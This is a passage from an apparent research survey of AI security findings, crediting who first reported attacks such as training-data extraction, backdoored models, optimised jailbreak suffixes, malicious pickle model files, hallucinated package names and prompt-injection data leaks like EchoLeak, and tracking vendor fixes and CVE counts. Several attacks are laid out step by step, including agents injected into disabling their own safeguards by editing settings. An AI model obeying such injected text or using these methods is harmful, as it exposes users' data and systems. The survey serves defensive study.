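Training-data extraction attacks recover the text a model was trained on. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) generated a large amount of text with OpenAI's GPT-2 and looked for passages with suspiciously high probability under the model. Common phrases also score highly, so they compared each score with a reference, such as the score from a second language model. Text that scored highly only under GPT-2 had probably been memorised. Of the 1,800 candidates they picked, more than 600 were word-for-word copies of training data,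 including one person's name, address and phone number. Many people had assumed that a model trained on so much text, with few repetitions, would not memorise individual documents. Earlier extraction attacks had worked only on small models in artificial setups, or for secrets that the attacker already partly knew. Carlini, Tramèr and three of their co-authors later helped to extend the attack to products in use, in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023).

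This discovery counts as mixed academic and commercial work because six of the paper's twelve authors listed only a company (Google, OpenAI or Apple), five listed only a university, and one listed both. These companies were model developers and other technology firms, whereas those behind the first prompt injection reports were security companies. OpenAI's staff also helped to confirm the matches with GPT-2's training data, because the company had never released it.

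### Backdoors and automatic jailbreaks

A backdoored model behaves normally until it meets a trigger that the attacker has chosen. *BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg at New York University, considered a customer who pays someone else to train a model or downloads one for free. A careful customer accepts the model only if it is accurate enough on examples they kept back. The attacker can pass that test by adding wrongly labelled examples containing the trigger to otherwise unchanged training data. Gu and colleagues trained a road-sign recogniser that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when they had a sticker on them, such as a yellow Post-it note. Accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than 1%. When they retrained a backdoored model for American signs on Swedish ones, the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average.

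*Neural Trojans* (2017) followed two months later with a similar warning about networks obtained from elsewhere. Geigel (2013), from the Polytechnic University of Puerto Rico, is a more serious rival to *BadNets*. He hid a malicious program in a network's weights and had a chosen input set it off, so he had both a compromised training set and a trigger four years before *BadNets*. But his attack also needed modified code around the network, while Gu's needs only the weights, so *BadNets* better matches the class of attack that defenders now worry about. Both are academic, so crediting one rather than the other doesn't change the comparison between groups.

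The last of these classes is the automatic jailbreak. People had been writing jailbreaks by hand, but this took ingenuity and the jailbreaks often stopped working. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) had a computer search for a string of characters to add after a forbidden request. The search tries to make the model begin its answer with agreement ("Sure, here is..."), because a model that has started to agree tends to continue. Formally, it minimises −log p(target), where p(target) is the probability of that opening. Because a word can't be changed slightly, as an image can, the method uses the gradient to list promising replacements at every position in the suffix, tests a random batch of them, keeps the best one and repeats.

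This method made Vicuna, an open model, produce the exact target text for 88 of 100 harmful strings, compared with 25 for an older method called AutoPrompt. Zou and colleagues then searched for suffixes that worked on many requests and several open models at once, and tried them on commercial products. The suffixes worked up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2, and 2.1% on Claude. The team shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing.

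The team was mixed, with members at Carnegie Mellon University, the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Google DeepMind and Bosch. They say that every part of their method already existed in a very similar form. AutoPrompt dates from 2020, and the "universal adversarial triggers" that Willison mentioned in 2022 are closely related. The team made such attacks reliable against models trained to refuse, so product makers had to plan for what had been a curiosity.

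### Code hidden in model files

Security firms have a better claim to having first found attacks on the software around a model. Python programs often save data in a format called pickle. A pickle file is a list of steps for rebuilding an object, and one of those steps can call a function that runs commands on the computer. Developers adopted pickle for saving trained models, so just loading a stranger's model could run an attacker's code and let the attacker take over the computer, even if the model was never used.

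Slaviero (2011), in *Sour Pickles*, a paper for the security firm SensePost, already describes attacking software through Python's pickle format as a "known capability", so AI security researchers did not discover it. He wrote tools and the exploitation guide he felt was missing, and surveyed public Python code to see how common the weakness was. According to InfoconDB's *Sour Pickles* (2011), he presented the work at Black Hat on 4 August 2011. His earlier posts on the firm's blog, signed marco, go back to November 2010. Between the first of those posts and the talk, Nelson Elhage, writing as nelhage (2011) on his own blog, showed how to attack a server that unpickled a login token before checking that it was genuine. Elhage counts as independent, but he wasn't the first to know about the weakness either.

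Security vendors then applied the old flaw to AI. Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, published an attack on pickled models in March 2021, along with Fickling, a free tool for inspecting such files. In December 2022 HiddenLayer hid ransomware in the weights of an image-recognition model and used pickle to launch it. JFrog, which sells tools for managing and securing software, reported in early 2024 that it had found around 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. JFrog's finding is the most persuasive of the three to a sceptic because people outside the company had uploaded the files.

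Trail of Bits has the best claim to the first report of attacks through model files. Like Pillar Security with rule files, it pointed out that people were trusting a kind of file that could be used to attack them. Geigel had already hidden a program in a neural network's weights in 2013, so academics also have a claim to part of what HiddenLayer demonstrated.

### Package names that do not exist

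Programmers commonly install packages, which are ready-made software from public registries, and language models often recommend packages that do not exist. Lanyado (2023), in *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?*, pointed out that an attacker could register one of these invented names and fill the package with malicious code, which the next developer who followed the model's advice would install. He published this at the security vendor Vulcan Cyber on 6 June 2023. SiliconANGLE's *New report warns of cybersecurity risks in generative AI technology* (2023) covered it the same day, which supports the date.

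Lanyado had put 457 programming questions to GPT-3.5. The model recommended at least one invented package for almost 30% of them, he writes in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, a follow-up from March 2024, when he worked at Lasso Security. Willison, in a post of the same name, reports that the follow-up used 2,500 questions in five programming languages and several models. One invented name, "huggingface-cli", came up repeatedly, as an attacker would need it to. Lanyado registered a harmless package under that name. Willison reports 30,000 downloads in three months. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* reports more than 15,000 and says it is unclear whether AI-written code caused them. Automated systems also download new packages, so neither figure shows how many developers were fooled.

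Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues then studied the problem on a much larger scale in *Package Hallucinations* (2025), testing 16 models. *PackMonitor* (2026) reports that the study covered about 40,000 questions and more than a million package recommendations. At least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. These figures are not directly comparable with Lanyado's 30%, because he counted questions and Spracklen's team counted packages. One answer can recommend several packages, so a model can name a nonexistent package in many answers even if most of the packages it recommends exist.

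Even the definition of "invented" affects the measured rate of invented packages. Some Python modules come with the language and are missing from the package registry, so a simple lookup wrongly counts them as invented. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average Python rate across eight models of 24.7% with a correction for those modules and 32.3% without it. This kind of mistake is much easier to find in an academic study with a published method than in a company's blog post.

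*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) credits Spracklen's team, and another led by Krishna, with the foundational empirical studies. That is fair for the measurements, but Lanyado described the attack first. The attack still works on current models. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a request that named a non-existent package, dotenv-vault-lite, fooled 16 of 17 models. The model with the lowest error rate in that study said that a different non-existent package came from Microsoft, which would reassure developers who check where software comes from.

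### Getting past Proofpoint's filter

Proofpoint sells a system that scores emails and blocks dangerous ones, and it put the scores in the email headers. Researchers from Silent Break Security, a security testing firm, collected the scores and used them to train a copy of the filter. By studying the copy, they learned which words earned a good score, and they wrote malicious emails that got past the real filter. AVID, a database of AI flaws, links the work to a talk at the DerbyCon security conference in 2019, and PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* names the testing firm. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020) dates the flaw's CVE record to 30 March 2020 and gives it a low severity score, 3.7 out of 10.

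Both parts of this attack came from universities. Dalvi's group had fooled spam filters fifteen years earlier, and Tramèr and colleagues had named spam detection as a setting where stealing a model could help an attacker evade it. Academics had also attacked detectors in actual use. *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (2021) credits Šrndić and a co-author as among the first to show that deployed PDF malware detectors were vulnerable. Another security firm, Skylight, published a way past Cylance's AI-based antivirus program in July 2019, two months before Silent Break's DerbyCon talk.

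Silent Break found a specific mistake that Proofpoint could correct. Nobody knows how to build a filter that is impossible to fool, but the company could stop showing attackers their scores.

### Properties of models and flaws in products

These cases suggest that academics find properties that many models share, while security firms find weaknesses in software that people use. This fits their incentives, since academics need to publish claims that hold beyond one product, and a firm's customers want to know whether the product they bought is safe.

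The difference affects what defenders can do with a finding. A general property is usually hard to remove. Zou and colleagues note that developers almost never use the best defences against adversarial images, because these are slow, make the model less accurate and stop only narrow kinds of attack. A flaw in the surrounding software is often easier to deal with, for example by saving models in a safer format or checking a package name before installing it. ShadowRay, a campaign against servers running the AI framework Ray, also exploited software of this kind. Vendors' findings can therefore do more for security in the short run than academic ones, even when they are less original.

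Many academic cases are partial exceptions. Tramèr's and Shokri's teams both attacked commercial services, and Zou's team jailbroke ChatGPT, but they mostly used the products as evidence for broader claims.

The commercial exceptions weaken this pattern more. Prompt injection is the most important property of language models found in this field since 2022, and people at security vendors supplied the idea for both the direct and the indirect form. Lanyado also started from a property, the tendency of models to invent things, and worked out the consequences for software. Endgame, another security firm, hosted the code for a paper of the sort one would expect from a university. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a program that learns by trial and error how to alter malware until a classifier lets it through.

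"Firms" is also too broad a category. Staff at Google and OpenAI helped to find two properties of models, adversarial examples in image recognition and memorised training data. They worked for companies that build AI, and did not sell protection from the attacks they described. A total for "industry research" that includes their work therefore overstates what security vendors found.

### All the classes together

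| Class | Date | First reporter | Group | Strongest rival claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial examples | September 2013 | Biggio and colleagues | Academic | Dalvi and colleagues on spam filters, 2004 |
| Model extraction | 2016 | Tramèr and colleagues | Academic | Lowd and Meek on simple classifiers, about a decade earlier |
| Membership inference | October 2016 | Shokri and colleagues | Academic | Older work on pooled data |
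| Backdoored models | August 2017 | Gu and colleagues | Academic | Geigel, 2013 |
| Evasion of a commercial classifier | July 2019 | Skylight, then Silent Break in September | Security vendor | Academic attacks on PDF malware detectors |
| Training-data extraction | December 2020 | Carlini and colleagues | Mixed: technology companies and universities | Earlier attacks on small models |
| Code hidden in model files | March 2021 | Trail of Bits | Security vendor | Geigel, 2013; general pickle attacks by 2011 |
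| Direct prompt injection | September 2022 | Branch and colleagues | Mixed: AI security vendor and university | Preamble's private report, May 2022 |
| Indirect prompt injection | February 2023 | Greshake and colleagues | Mixed: security vendor, university and public institute | Hijacked Twitter bot, September 2022 |
| Self-spreading prompts | 2023 | Greshake and colleagues | Mixed, as above | Email worm by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024 |
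| Instructions in memory | 2023 | Greshake and colleagues | Mixed, as above | Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT, 2024 |
| Image-link leak | Spring 2023 | Samoilenko | Independent | Rehberger's reports on many products |
| Invented package names | June 2023 | Lanyado | Security vendor | Spracklen and colleagues, for the measurement |
| Optimised jailbreak suffixes | July 2023 | Zou and colleagues | Mixed: university, non-profit and companies | AutoPrompt, 2020 |
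| Invisible instructions | January 2024 | Goodside | Independent | Academic work on invisible characters, 2021 |
| Poisoned rule files | March 2025 | Pillar Security | AI security vendor | Attacks on code completion, 2023 |
| Poisoned tool descriptions | April 2025 | Invariant Labs, for MCP | AI security vendor | Academic study of plugins, 2023 |

Of the 17 rows, security vendors have five, academic teams four, independent researchers two and mixed teams six. The academic rows all date from 2013 to 2017, when hardly any firms sold protection for AI. The most capable models now belong to companies, and some of the academics who study them work in mixed teams, which probably helps explain why no purely academic team has a later row.

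Merging channel variants into their parent classes removes six rows. Invisible instructions, self-spreading prompts, memory, rule files and tool descriptions count as prompt injection, and evading a commercial filter counts as a case of adversarial examples. That leaves 11 classes: four academic, four mixed, two from security vendors (model files and package names) and one independent. A stricter merger would also count optimised suffixes as adversarial examples and drop model files because they exploit an old Python flaw. Of the nine remaining classes, a security vendor would have found only one alone, Lanyado's work on package names.

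How one credits mixed teams matters about as much. If credit goes to the people who had the idea, security vendors get both direct and indirect prompt injection, and tie with academics at four each in the list of 11. In the full table, the same rule gives vendors nine of 17, counting all of Greshake's rows for his employer. With the same dates, security vendors' share of the first reports can therefore range from a ninth to just over half.

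## Fix records: what product makers changed after a report

Product makers respond to reports in very different ways, and they use the word "fixed" for very different amounts of work.

### A scale for fixes

The weakest response to a report is to change nothing. In July 2025 Tenable told GitHub that file names in a project could carry hidden instructions to Copilot Chat, GitHub's coding assistant. According to Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, GitHub answered that this was not a security issue because users are supposed to say whether they trust a project before working on it. In 2026 Cursor gave a similar answer to a report that its command-line agent could plant a program on a Windows computer and then run it. Cursor closed the report as "informative" and had not fixed the flaw when Cymulate's *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* came out.

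Such refusals are sometimes reasonable, because an agent that runs commands inside a project will always be risky if the project is hostile. GitHub's reply to PromptArmor, reported in *GitHub Copilot CLI Downloads and Executes Malware*, is harder to defend. The agent downloaded and ran malware without any user approval, and GitHub confirmed the finding but called it a known issue without significant risk.

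The next step up is for the maker to block the reported example. Rehberger was once able to make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal its hidden instructions by asking for them in German. Microsoft blocked that, and also stopped Copilot from answering a plain request to list its tools. He then asked for an XML document (a structured text file) listing the tools' names, and Copilot wrote one, as he describes in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* (2026).

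A maker can also restrict a feature that the attack relied on, for example by no longer showing links to outside websites. This stops attacks that nobody has reported yet. But users lose part of the feature, and any gap in the restriction makes the attack possible again.

The best outcome is a class-level fix, which also stops variants of the reported attack. For the image-link leak, that means never loading an image from an outside server. No product maker has such a fix for prompt injection itself. Makers can usually only block one way of causing harm, which leaves the model as easy to fool as before.

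*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of ordinary software in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely. Nobody has measured the same rate for AI products. The cases below suggest that it is much higher, but they may overstate it because researchers publish the bypasses they find and rarely mention the fixes they couldn't bypass.

### Why hosted fixes leave so little trace

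Most AI assistants run on the product maker's own servers. When the maker changes the software there, every user gets the new version at once, with nothing to install and often no announcement. CVE records mainly help people work out whether their version is safe, so the maker of a hosted service has less reason to request one.

Researchers often learn of a fix only because their attack stops working. That is weak evidence of a fix, since an attack can also fail because the maker has switched models or added a filter that recognises one particular file. In late 2025 Rehberger got the Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser to put a user's stored memories into a web address and open it. When he tried again in 2026, Copilot refused the document he uploaded, and Microsoft could no longer make the attack work either. He guesses that Microsoft had added filters. If so, they may block only his example,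 and an outsider can't tell whether they block other versions of the attack.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot: 2024, 2025 and 2026

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an employee's emails, documents and chats. Rehberger's 2024 attack began with an email or shared document containing instructions. When the user asked Copilot about it, the instructions made Copilot search for other emails, such as one with a login code. Copilot then hid their contents in a link as invisible characters. The link looked ordinary, but clicking it sent the hidden text to the attacker.

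Rehberger needed the click because Microsoft had already blocked an easier route, automatic image loading, after he reported it in Bing Chat in 2023. According to Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* (2024), Microsoft closed his report on the invisible characters within a day, as low severity. It opened a case in February, after he sent the full attack, and by 2 July the attack no longer worked. Copilot also seemed to have stopped showing links. He asked Microsoft to explain the fix so that others could learn from it, but got no reply.

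EchoLeak came from Aim Labs, the research team of the security vendor Aim Security, and it needed no click. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how it worked:

1. The attacker sent an email whose instructions seemed to be for the human recipient. It never mentioned AI, so Microsoft's prompt injection filter let it through.
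2. The email was long, and its sections had titles such as a guide to "HR FAQs". Copilot was therefore likely to retrieve it when the employee asked an everyday question.
3. The instructions told the model to take the most sensitive information it could see and put it into the address of an image.
4. Copilot removed ordinary links and images that pointed outside the company. But Markdown, the simple formatting language it used, also lets a writer put the address on a separate line, and Copilot missed addresses in that form.
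5. The browser would load images only from an approved list of sites. The list included Microsoft Teams, and Aim Labs found a Teams address that would fetch any other address on request, so Teams passed the data to the attacker.

Aim Labs reported the attack in January 2025. According to TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*, Microsoft took nearly five months to fix it, and reportedly had a patch ready in April but found further flaws in May.

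The 2024 fix probably failed in part. Rehberger had advised Microsoft not to display links at all if possible. The link removal that Aim Labs encountered looks like Microsoft's implementation of that advice, although Microsoft has never confirmed this. If Copilot had recognised every way of writing an outside address, both the clickable and the automatic versions of EchoLeak would have failed at step 4. The hole in Teams is a separate mistake that the 2024 report would not have led Microsoft to find.

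Ravia's headline claim that EchoLeak was the "first practical attack" is slightly overstated. Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products, and Rehberger's Bing Chat attack had loaded images without a click two years earlier. According to Ravia, earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at the hostile content or could steal only certain data. Overcoming those limits was a real advance. The article also promotes Aim's product for blocking such attacks.

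In October 2025 Rehberger reported another way to get data out of Copilot, using a new panel that displayed web pages inside the chat. The panel removed images but still loaded fonts, and the list of sites approved for fonts was even looser than the one for images. An injected instruction could make Copilot put an email's text into a font's address and open the panel by itself.

| | Rehberger, 2024 | Aim Labs, 2025 | Rehberger, 2025–26 |
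| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Way in | Email or shared document | Email | Shared document |
| Way out | Invisible text in a link | Image address passed on by Teams | Font address in a preview panel |
| What the user had to do | Ask about the document, then click | Ask an ordinary question | Send Copilot any message |
| Time from full report to fix | At most 143 days | Nearly five months | 140 days |
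| CVE record | None named | CVE-2025-32711 | CVE-2026-24299 |

Microsoft responded in much the same way to the independent researcher and the security vendor, and their findings were similar. Each fix restricted a feature, and the next attacker used another part of the product that could contact an outside server. The fixes were also fairly slow. Lbath and colleagues found that the median time to a fix at the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes reports on to software makers, has been between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016.

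Copilot's memory has a similar history. Rehberger reported in October 2025 that a hostile file could write false memories into the consumer version, and Microsoft told him it had fixed this by 6 December. Varonis, a data security vendor, reported in December that a web page could also write false memories, which the earlier fix evidently did not prevent. Microsoft patched this second flaw, CVE-2026-24301, on 18 August 2026, about eight months after the Varonis report, according to United Nations University.

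### Gemini: calendar invitations and log files

Google's Gemini differs in that the two sets of reports hardly overlap. In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the victim asked Gemini about the week's events, it read the title and could then delete appointments or operate devices in the victim's home. Nassi and Cohen were at universities and Yair was at the security vendor SafeBreach, so the team counts as mixed. Because Gemini was less likely to act immediately after reading outside text, the team borrowed independent researcher Rehberger's trick of planting an instruction that takes effect at the user's next message, such as "thanks".

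The researchers reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Google responded with several general defences, including more requests for confirmation before sensitive actions. Andy Wen, a security manager at Google, told *Wired* that the study had sped up the rollout. Product makers rarely say this much about whether a study changed what they would otherwise have done, though Google had little to lose by giving the researchers credit.

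Tenable's reports that September covered three narrower flaws. In one, an attacker sent a web request containing instructions to a company's server, the server logged it, and Gemini followed the instructions when an engineer asked it to summarise the log. Google then stopped showing links in those summaries. The mixed team's work led to broader changes, but the calendar study had not examined log summaries.

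### ChatGPT's image links

The ChatGPT flaw that leaked data through image links has the longest fix record in this field. Rehberger reported it to OpenAI in April 2023. Late that year, in RedMonk's *Simon Willison on Industry’s Tardy Response to the AI Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, Willison complained that OpenAI did not regard it as a problem. He thought it should be easy to fix, and pointed out that Google had already fixed a similar flaw in Bard. The Bard attack was more complicated because Google already limited images to its own web addresses, so the attacker had to run a data-collecting program on one of them.

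In December 2023 OpenAI added a check called url_safe, which decides whether ChatGPT may load an image from a given address. The check covered only the website, and the iPhone app kept leaking data through images. OpenAI closed Rehberger's May 2024 report on false memories as a model safety issue rather than a security issue. In June he showed OpenAI how those memories could make the leak continue in every later conversation. According to the timeline in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* (2024), OpenAI fixed the app in September 2024, 17 months after the first report.

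Researchers later bypassed the check. It allowed a range of addresses belonging to Microsoft's cloud service, where anyone can rent storage and read the log of visitors. Rehberger rented storage there and published the bypass in August 2025 in Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*. Three months later, Tenable got past the same check through Bing. The Hacker News (2025) reported that ChatGPT allowed links to bing.com, including advertising links that forward visitors to other sites, so a link that appeared safe could lead to an attacker's site.

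Tenable also bypassed a stronger protection. ChatGPT leaves most web browsing to a second model that has no access to the user's memories or conversation, so an injection there should do little harm. But Tenable passed instructions to ChatGPT through the second model's output. ChatGPT's design resembles Willison's dual-model design but lacks its most important rule, that the privileged model must never receive untrusted text.

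OpenAI and Google have since described another restriction, in which the assistant automatically opens only addresses that a search engine has already indexed as public. An address containing somebody's password wouldn't be in the index, so the assistant won't open it. Rehberger recommends this restriction to Microsoft but says it is not a complete fix. An attacker could publish one page for each letter of the alphabet, wait for the search engine to index them, and have the assistant open them in the order that spells the password. This method is slow, so the restriction still protects against large thefts.

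An independent researcher did most of the work here. Two years later, Tenable showed that OpenAI was still repairing its list of trusted sites rather than the design.

### A month of reports

Rehberger's Month of AI Bugs, in August 2025, allows a rough count of fixes across many product makers. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts. Excluding one on research agents in general and one that demonstrates a virus, 27 posts cover 15 products. The table counts a fix as confirmed only if it is mentioned in the post's title or a CVE record.

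| Product | Posts | Confirmed fix | CVE record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amp | 3 | Yes, all three | None named |
| Cursor | 1 | Yes | CVE-2025-54132 |
| Claude Code | 1 | Yes | CVE-2025-55284 |
| GitHub Copilot | 1 | Yes | CVE-2025-53773 |
| Devin | 3 | No, and no answer for over 120 days | None named |
| Windsurf | 4 | No | None named |
| Amazon Q Developer, Google Jules | 3 each | No | None named |
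| OpenHands | 2 | No | None named |
| ChatGPT, ChatGPT Codex, Anthropic's file-access server, Manus, AWS Kiro, Cline | 1 each | No | None named |

That makes six confirmed fixes out of 27. The true number is higher, because Rehberger says that many product makers fixed their flaws quickly, and a title may not mention a fix. But Willison found an "alarming number" of flaws that were still not fixed when the disclosure deadline passed. He thought that in most of these cases a fix would have made the tool much less useful. A coding agent, for example, has little use if it can't run commands or reach the internet.

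All three CVE records are for programs that people install on their own computers, and none are for agents that run on their makers' servers, such as Devin and Jules. A comparison based on CVE records would therefore miss most of Rehberger's findings from that month.

The list also suggests that product makers learn little from each other's fixes. Jules, Amp, Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf all followed invisible instructions 19 months after Goodside published that trick. In both Amp and GitHub Copilot, an injected instruction could make the agent remove its safeguards by editing its own settings.

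### Two research attacks that changed live services

University researchers helped produce two of the clearest changes to live services. Both teams also included people from Google DeepMind, so the papers count as mixed, although people usually call them academic.

Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues described the earlier attack in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, it eventually began to print text from its training data instead. They extracted more than 10,000 memorised passages with about $200 of queries. The team told OpenAI at the end of August 2023 and published 90 days later. ChatGPT then began to object to requests for endless repetition. This change blocked only the reported example, since the model had still memorised the text. The researchers also noted that stopping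 an exploit does not remove the weakness behind it.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues copied the last layer of commercial models. To choose its next word, a language model computes a list h of d numbers that sums up the text so far, and multiplies it by a fixed table W:

z = W·h

The result z has one score for every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, which can be 100,000 or more. But each z is a combination of the same d columns of W, so if an attacker collects more than d of these score lists, the extra ones are combinations of the others. The attacker can find d by counting the independent lists. With a bit more algebra, the attacker can also recover W itself from the same lists, up to a change of coordinates.

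OpenAI's service returned only the few highest scores, but it let customers raise the score of any word they chose. The team raised each word's score enough to make it visible, then worked out the original score. Copying the last layer of two older OpenAI models cost under $20. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response, and OpenAI stopped customers from combining the two features in the way the attack required. OpenAI's change restricted a feature rather than blocking a specific example, and it made the attack much more expensive for everyone, including attackers who had never read the paper.

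Neither change required a product maker to recognise hostile text, which probably explains why the second was cleaner than most fixes for prompt injection. The leak came from numbers that OpenAI had chosen to release, so it could respond by releasing fewer of them.

### Would somebody else have found it?

The best evidence of whether a fix would have happened anyway is how often other people independently find the same flaw. For ordinary software, Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put the yearly rate at 15% to 20% in *Taking Stock* (2017). The lower figure is for flaws that people were keeping secret to use themselves, and the higher one is for flaws reported to makers of popular software, such as browsers, in which many people were looking for flaws.

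The rate makes a large difference to how much credit a finder deserves. Let r be the chance that somebody else finds the flaw within a year, and assume that this chance stays the same from year to year. The average wait for the next finder, in years, is then

wait = −1 / ln(1 − r)

With r at 5.7%, the wait is 17 years. Few AI products will last that long, so the finder can take nearly all the credit for the fix. At 20%, the wait is about four and a half years. If r were 90%, the wait would be five months, and the finder would have brought the fix forward by only about that much.

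Nobody has measured r for flaws in AI products, but several cases suggest it is high. The best documented is GitHub Copilot's CVE-2025-53773. Copilot could edit a project's files, including its settings file, without asking. An injected instruction could therefore switch on automatic approval of every action and then run any command on the developer's computer. Rehberger reported this on 29 June 2025. Microsoft told him a few weeks later that it was already tracking the issue, and released a fix in August, according to Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*.

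Microsoft credits the discovery to Rehberger, Markus Vervier of the security firm Persistent Security Industries, and Ari Marzuk, who is listed with his own website. Persistent Security's *Part III* (2025) also dates the company's report to June. The two reports were therefore less than a month apart, and the fix would probably have come out on the same day without Rehberger's. His report may still have improved the fix, because when Microsoft asked for more information, he pointed out other files that an agent could misuse in the same way.

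In December 2025, after the fix, *RCE via Indirect Prompt Injection in VSCode with Github Copilot* (veganmosfet, 2025) demonstrated another attack that ran code on a developer's computer, this time when the developer asked Copilot to summarise a downloaded project. GitHub's own researchers also look for such flaws, so outside researchers will be competing with them to find the next one. GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin found that he could reliably trick even the most resistant model he tested, The Stack reported.

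Several other flaws also had more than one finder. Samoilenko published the ChatGPT image leak in April 2023, the same month Rehberger reported it to OpenAI. A team at the University of Southern California published a closely related attack on a model's last layer within days of Carlini's paper. In Rehberger's Month of AI Bugs, at least two of the 27 product posts describe flaws that others had also found, one in GitHub Copilot and one in Anthropic's file-access server. That is 7% within a few months, counting only the duplicates that became public. These examples can't give a reliable rate, though, because people notice when a flaw has several finders but can't tell when nobody else would have found it.

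Language models are probably making it more common for different parties to find the same flaw. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a widely used programming language, within six weeks of each other, and attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug they find with a language model as already public.

Researchers can also speed up a fix by showing that a known flaw has worse consequences than first reported. OpenAI knew about the image leak from April 2023 and did nothing until December, so another early finder would have made little difference. Rehberger's main contribution was to keep reporting more serious consequences until OpenAI fixed the app as well. Security vendors can do this too, as Tenable did with the Bing bypass, and they have the staff to keep doing it.

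That kind of persistence may be becoming more valuable than discovery, because a maintainer with thousands of unread reports gains very little from one more, whoever sends it. Lbath and colleagues compared programmes that report flaws in ordinary software. Outside maintainers fixed 82 of the 87 flaws that Google's Big Sleep project reported, but only 165 of the 3,216 that Anthropic sent them directly and in bulk. The programmes differ in what they examine and how serious the flaws are, so the reporting method does not explain the whole gap.

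## CVE records: how many catalogued flaws each group found

The CVE catalogue is public and covers software of every kind, but the main published counts of its AI-related records sort them by year, product or severity and leave out who found the flaw. Ranking commercial, academic and independent researchers would require a new count, and the result would depend heavily on the counting rules.

### What the totals contain

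The largest count comes from Trend Micro, which publishes its AI research as TrendAI. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues started with 330,239 CVE records and classed 6,086 from 2018 to 2025 as AI-related. Of these, 2,130 were from 2025, or 4.42% of all records published that year. They used a keyword search to find candidates, then a language model to check them and sort them into eight overlapping categories.

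Just over half of the 6,086 flaws are in GPU software and hardware, such as Nvidia's drivers. GPUs run most AI models, but they also run video games, so a memory error in a driver affects gamers as well as AI users. The categories closest to prompt injection are much smaller, with 363 records for AI agents and 102 for MCP servers. Together they make up less than 8% of the total, even if no record is in both.

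The MCP figure also probably contains a mistake. Girnus and colleagues date 95 of the 102 records to 2025 and none to 2024, so the other seven must be from 2023 or earlier, before MCP existed. The keyword search may have matched something else with the same initials. Seven records hardly matter in a total of 6,086, but the description of the method includes no human check or error rate, so there could be many more such mistakes.

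The number of AI-related CVE records rose by 34.6% in 2025, about twice as fast as CVE records in general. This was much slower than in 2024, when the number rose by 129%, from 692 to 1,583, yet Trend Micro's report describes 2025 as a year of "sustained acceleration". Trend Micro is a security vendor, so it gains when customers believe that AI flaws are multiplying.

These numbers depend heavily on who is looking for flaws. In an earlier jump, AI records rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, which Girnus and colleagues attribute to Google's security audits of TensorFlow, its software for building machine-learning models. TensorFlow presumably didn't become much less safe in a year, but people searched it more carefully and recorded what they found. The total doesn't separate flaws found by Google's own staff from those found by outsiders, so it can't be used to compare the two groups.

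Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, studied a much smaller set more closely. They collected 295 security advisories about open-source packages that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026. They also began with a keyword search, but then reviewed all 133 affected packages by hand. A quarter of the packages, which accounted for 35 of the advisories, had nothing to do with language models, so other counts that rely on keywords may also include unrelated flaws.

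They found no new class of coding mistake specific to language models. The most common mistakes were old ones: letting an attacker insert code (24 advisories), letting an attacker insert commands (22), and loading untrusted data unsafely (22), which is the problem with pickle files.

An advisory's label can leave out how an attacker would exploit the flaw. For example, one advisory for spacy-llm, a package for using language models to process text, is labelled code injection. That correctly describes the programming error but omits that an attacker can exploit it through a prompt template. When two members of the team labelled 100 advisories by how an attack would reach the system, 18 involved prompt injection. The study therefore shows that most catalogued flaws in these packages come from familiar coding errors, which security firms have known how to find for decades, but it doesn't show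 that prompt injection is nothing new.

The study also covers only open-source packages that people install, so it excludes assistants that run entirely on their maker's servers, such as Devin.

### What a count by finder would need

Neither study counts flaws by finder, but someone could do so using the credit field, an optional part of a CVE record that names the people or organisations who found the flaw. This would require selecting the AI-related records, looking up each credited finder's stated affiliation when they reported the flaw, and deciding how to divide shared credits. Records with the same underlying cause would also need a label so they could be grouped.

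Missing names are the biggest obstacle. Only 43% of the CVE records from 2026 name a finder, according to Lbath and colleagues. If a fraction c of records names a finder, and a group found a share s of those, then the group's true share of all records is somewhere between

c·s and c·s + (1 − c).

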